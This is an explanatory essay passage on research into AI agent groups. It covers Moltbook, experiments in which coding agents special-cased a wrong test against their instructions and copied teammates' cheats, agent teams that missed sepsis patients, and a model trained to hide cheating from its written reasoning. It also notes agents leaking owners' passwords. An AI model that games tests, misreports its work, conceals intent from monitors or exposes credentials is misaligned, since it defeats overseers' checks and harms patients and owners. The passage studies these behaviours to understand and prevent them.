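Some sceptics went too far in denying that the agents acted on their own. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict, "more puppetry than autonomy", and an industry expert's claim that nothing happens there without explicit human direction. But an owner who writes a personality file doesn't approve each post, just as X's staff don't approve each recommendation. Agents were reading and answering one another on a larger scale than in any earlier experiment. Brach and colleagues also found that agents had published passwords and access keys, which could harm their owners whether or not anyone intended it.

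However, the agents had little shared social life. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the first three and a half days, 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of templates. To conspire in public, the agents would have needed to reply to each other more often.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) later reported a slower change in the group in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to June and measured how similar they were in meaning. Over several weeks, individual agents' posts became less varied, and different agents became slightly more alike. The researchers also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Those with the most original agents valued novelty, supplied unusual material and changed it when the output became repetitive. These habits suggest a possible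 alternative to saying that the group wanted conformity, but the study can't show that they kept the agents original, because the researchers selected owners partly by how original their agents already were.

### One accepted cheat

Experiments can separate causes that occur together on a public forum. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. If a test required 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, a correct program would fail it, and a program could pass only by including a special case for that question. The instructions forbade such special cases and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

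Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often its agents cheated, with figures from several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing by other agents | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

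The team's cheating would stop as soon as the label or the record changed, whereas a settled wish to cheat should persist through either change. Someone who looked only at the third row might still conclude that the team wanted to cheat, and this would nearly always correctly predict what the next agent to open that team's record would do.

Vaid found that one sentence could lead agents to cheat even without an example to copy. When single agents were told that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty team record without the sentence. Agents often cited the acceptance of earlier work as their reason. The automatic check accepted cheating that the instructions prohibited, and agents treated that acceptance as permission. They also learned a working method from a teammate's cheat, which may be why many copied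 it even after a rejection.

Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Neighbours might cheat for a shared reason, so this comparison alone can't prove copying, but the experiments that changed only what agents saw make copying the best explanation. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

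Each agent that cheated in the first experiment had an aim of its own, in the working sense used earlier for the planning ranker. It wrote its own code instead of repeating its teammate's, so it was adapting a method to get past a test. "It is trying to pass" predicts this behavior better than "it is repeating what it read". Vaid didn't find an aim that the agents shared, such as getting others to cheat.

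Not every model gave in to the pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

### Nine agents and a missed diagnosis

A team can also do harm because its members leave a problem to one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 patients at $500 each,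 the average would be $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. A second task was to build a news recommender that would attract many views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles, which was difficult because most of the popular articles were false. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety, measured by sepsis cases caught or by the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

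| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | News: team's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

In the sepsis task, the Mythos team caught far fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model with the same two goals, so the model had no fixed preference for savings. An observer who saw only the team's program might say that the team wanted to save money at patients' expense. That observer would also have expected a large shortfall in the news task, where the same model had the smallest. The aim of saving money came from the people who wrote the task.

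Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Another AI model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents did. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank by 84 per cent, from 24 points to 4.

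For the news recommender, the same explanation accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that figure wasn't statistically significant. Even for sepsis, the 84 per cent isn't a proven causal share, because the researchers observed the agents' testing and fixing but didn't assign it. They did randomly assign the ways of organising a team, and found that reviews and group chats didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code.

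### How agents differ from a feed

A feed-ranking algorithm such as X's mostly predicts reactions and adds up a score, so any statement about what it wants comes from someone else. Language-model agents can state goals, plan several steps ahead and explain their choices. When an agent writes that it intends to deceive its owner, people should take that more seriously than a user's guess about a feed, but as Moltbook shows, they should still check who supplied the words.

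Investigators also have better evidence about agents. They can run the same model alone and in a team, change a single label and repeat the session dozens of times, whereas nobody can repeat a Facebook user's experience of 2018 with a different feed. They can read the agents' messages and written reasoning too, as Srinivasan and colleagues did.

Those logs do not record everything that influenced the agent, however. Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, and therefore gives more weight to the experiments with labels. Vaid cites research by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. A log with no sign of a plan is thus weaker evidence of innocence if training has rewarded the model for hiding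 such signs.

### A plot or a pressure?

Mistaking pressure to cheat for a conspiracy can lead people to choose a harmful remedy. Somebody who thought Vaid's agents were conspiring might stop them from sending messages. But the cheater's endorsement of the cheat in the team's chat did not increase cheating, since 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it. When an honest agent posted a warning, only 18 did. Closing the chat would have blocked the warnings without changing the shared record, which spread the cheat. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would remove the reward for cheating.

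Dismissing talk of aims as anthropomorphism is also risky. An operator who thinks that agents merely imitate text may block one way of cheating and assume that the problem is solved, but agents that are trying to pass the test may find another. Investigators could try to tell the two cases apart by removing the reward to see whether the behaviour stops, then restoring it and blocking the usual method to see whether the agents look for a new one. This is similar to asking whether a recommender would choose differently if its choices had different effects. To test for a shared plan, investigators could check whether agents divide up the work of evading the block, or protect each other from discovery when they get no reward for it.

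The same approach would help with a post that calls for private spaces away from humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes judging such posts by their causes and effects instead of asking whether the agents are only playing a role. The post that Karpathy shared had a human author, so it wasn't evidence that agents wanted to hide. But an agent that read it could still have acted on it, and we could find that out only by checking what it did next.
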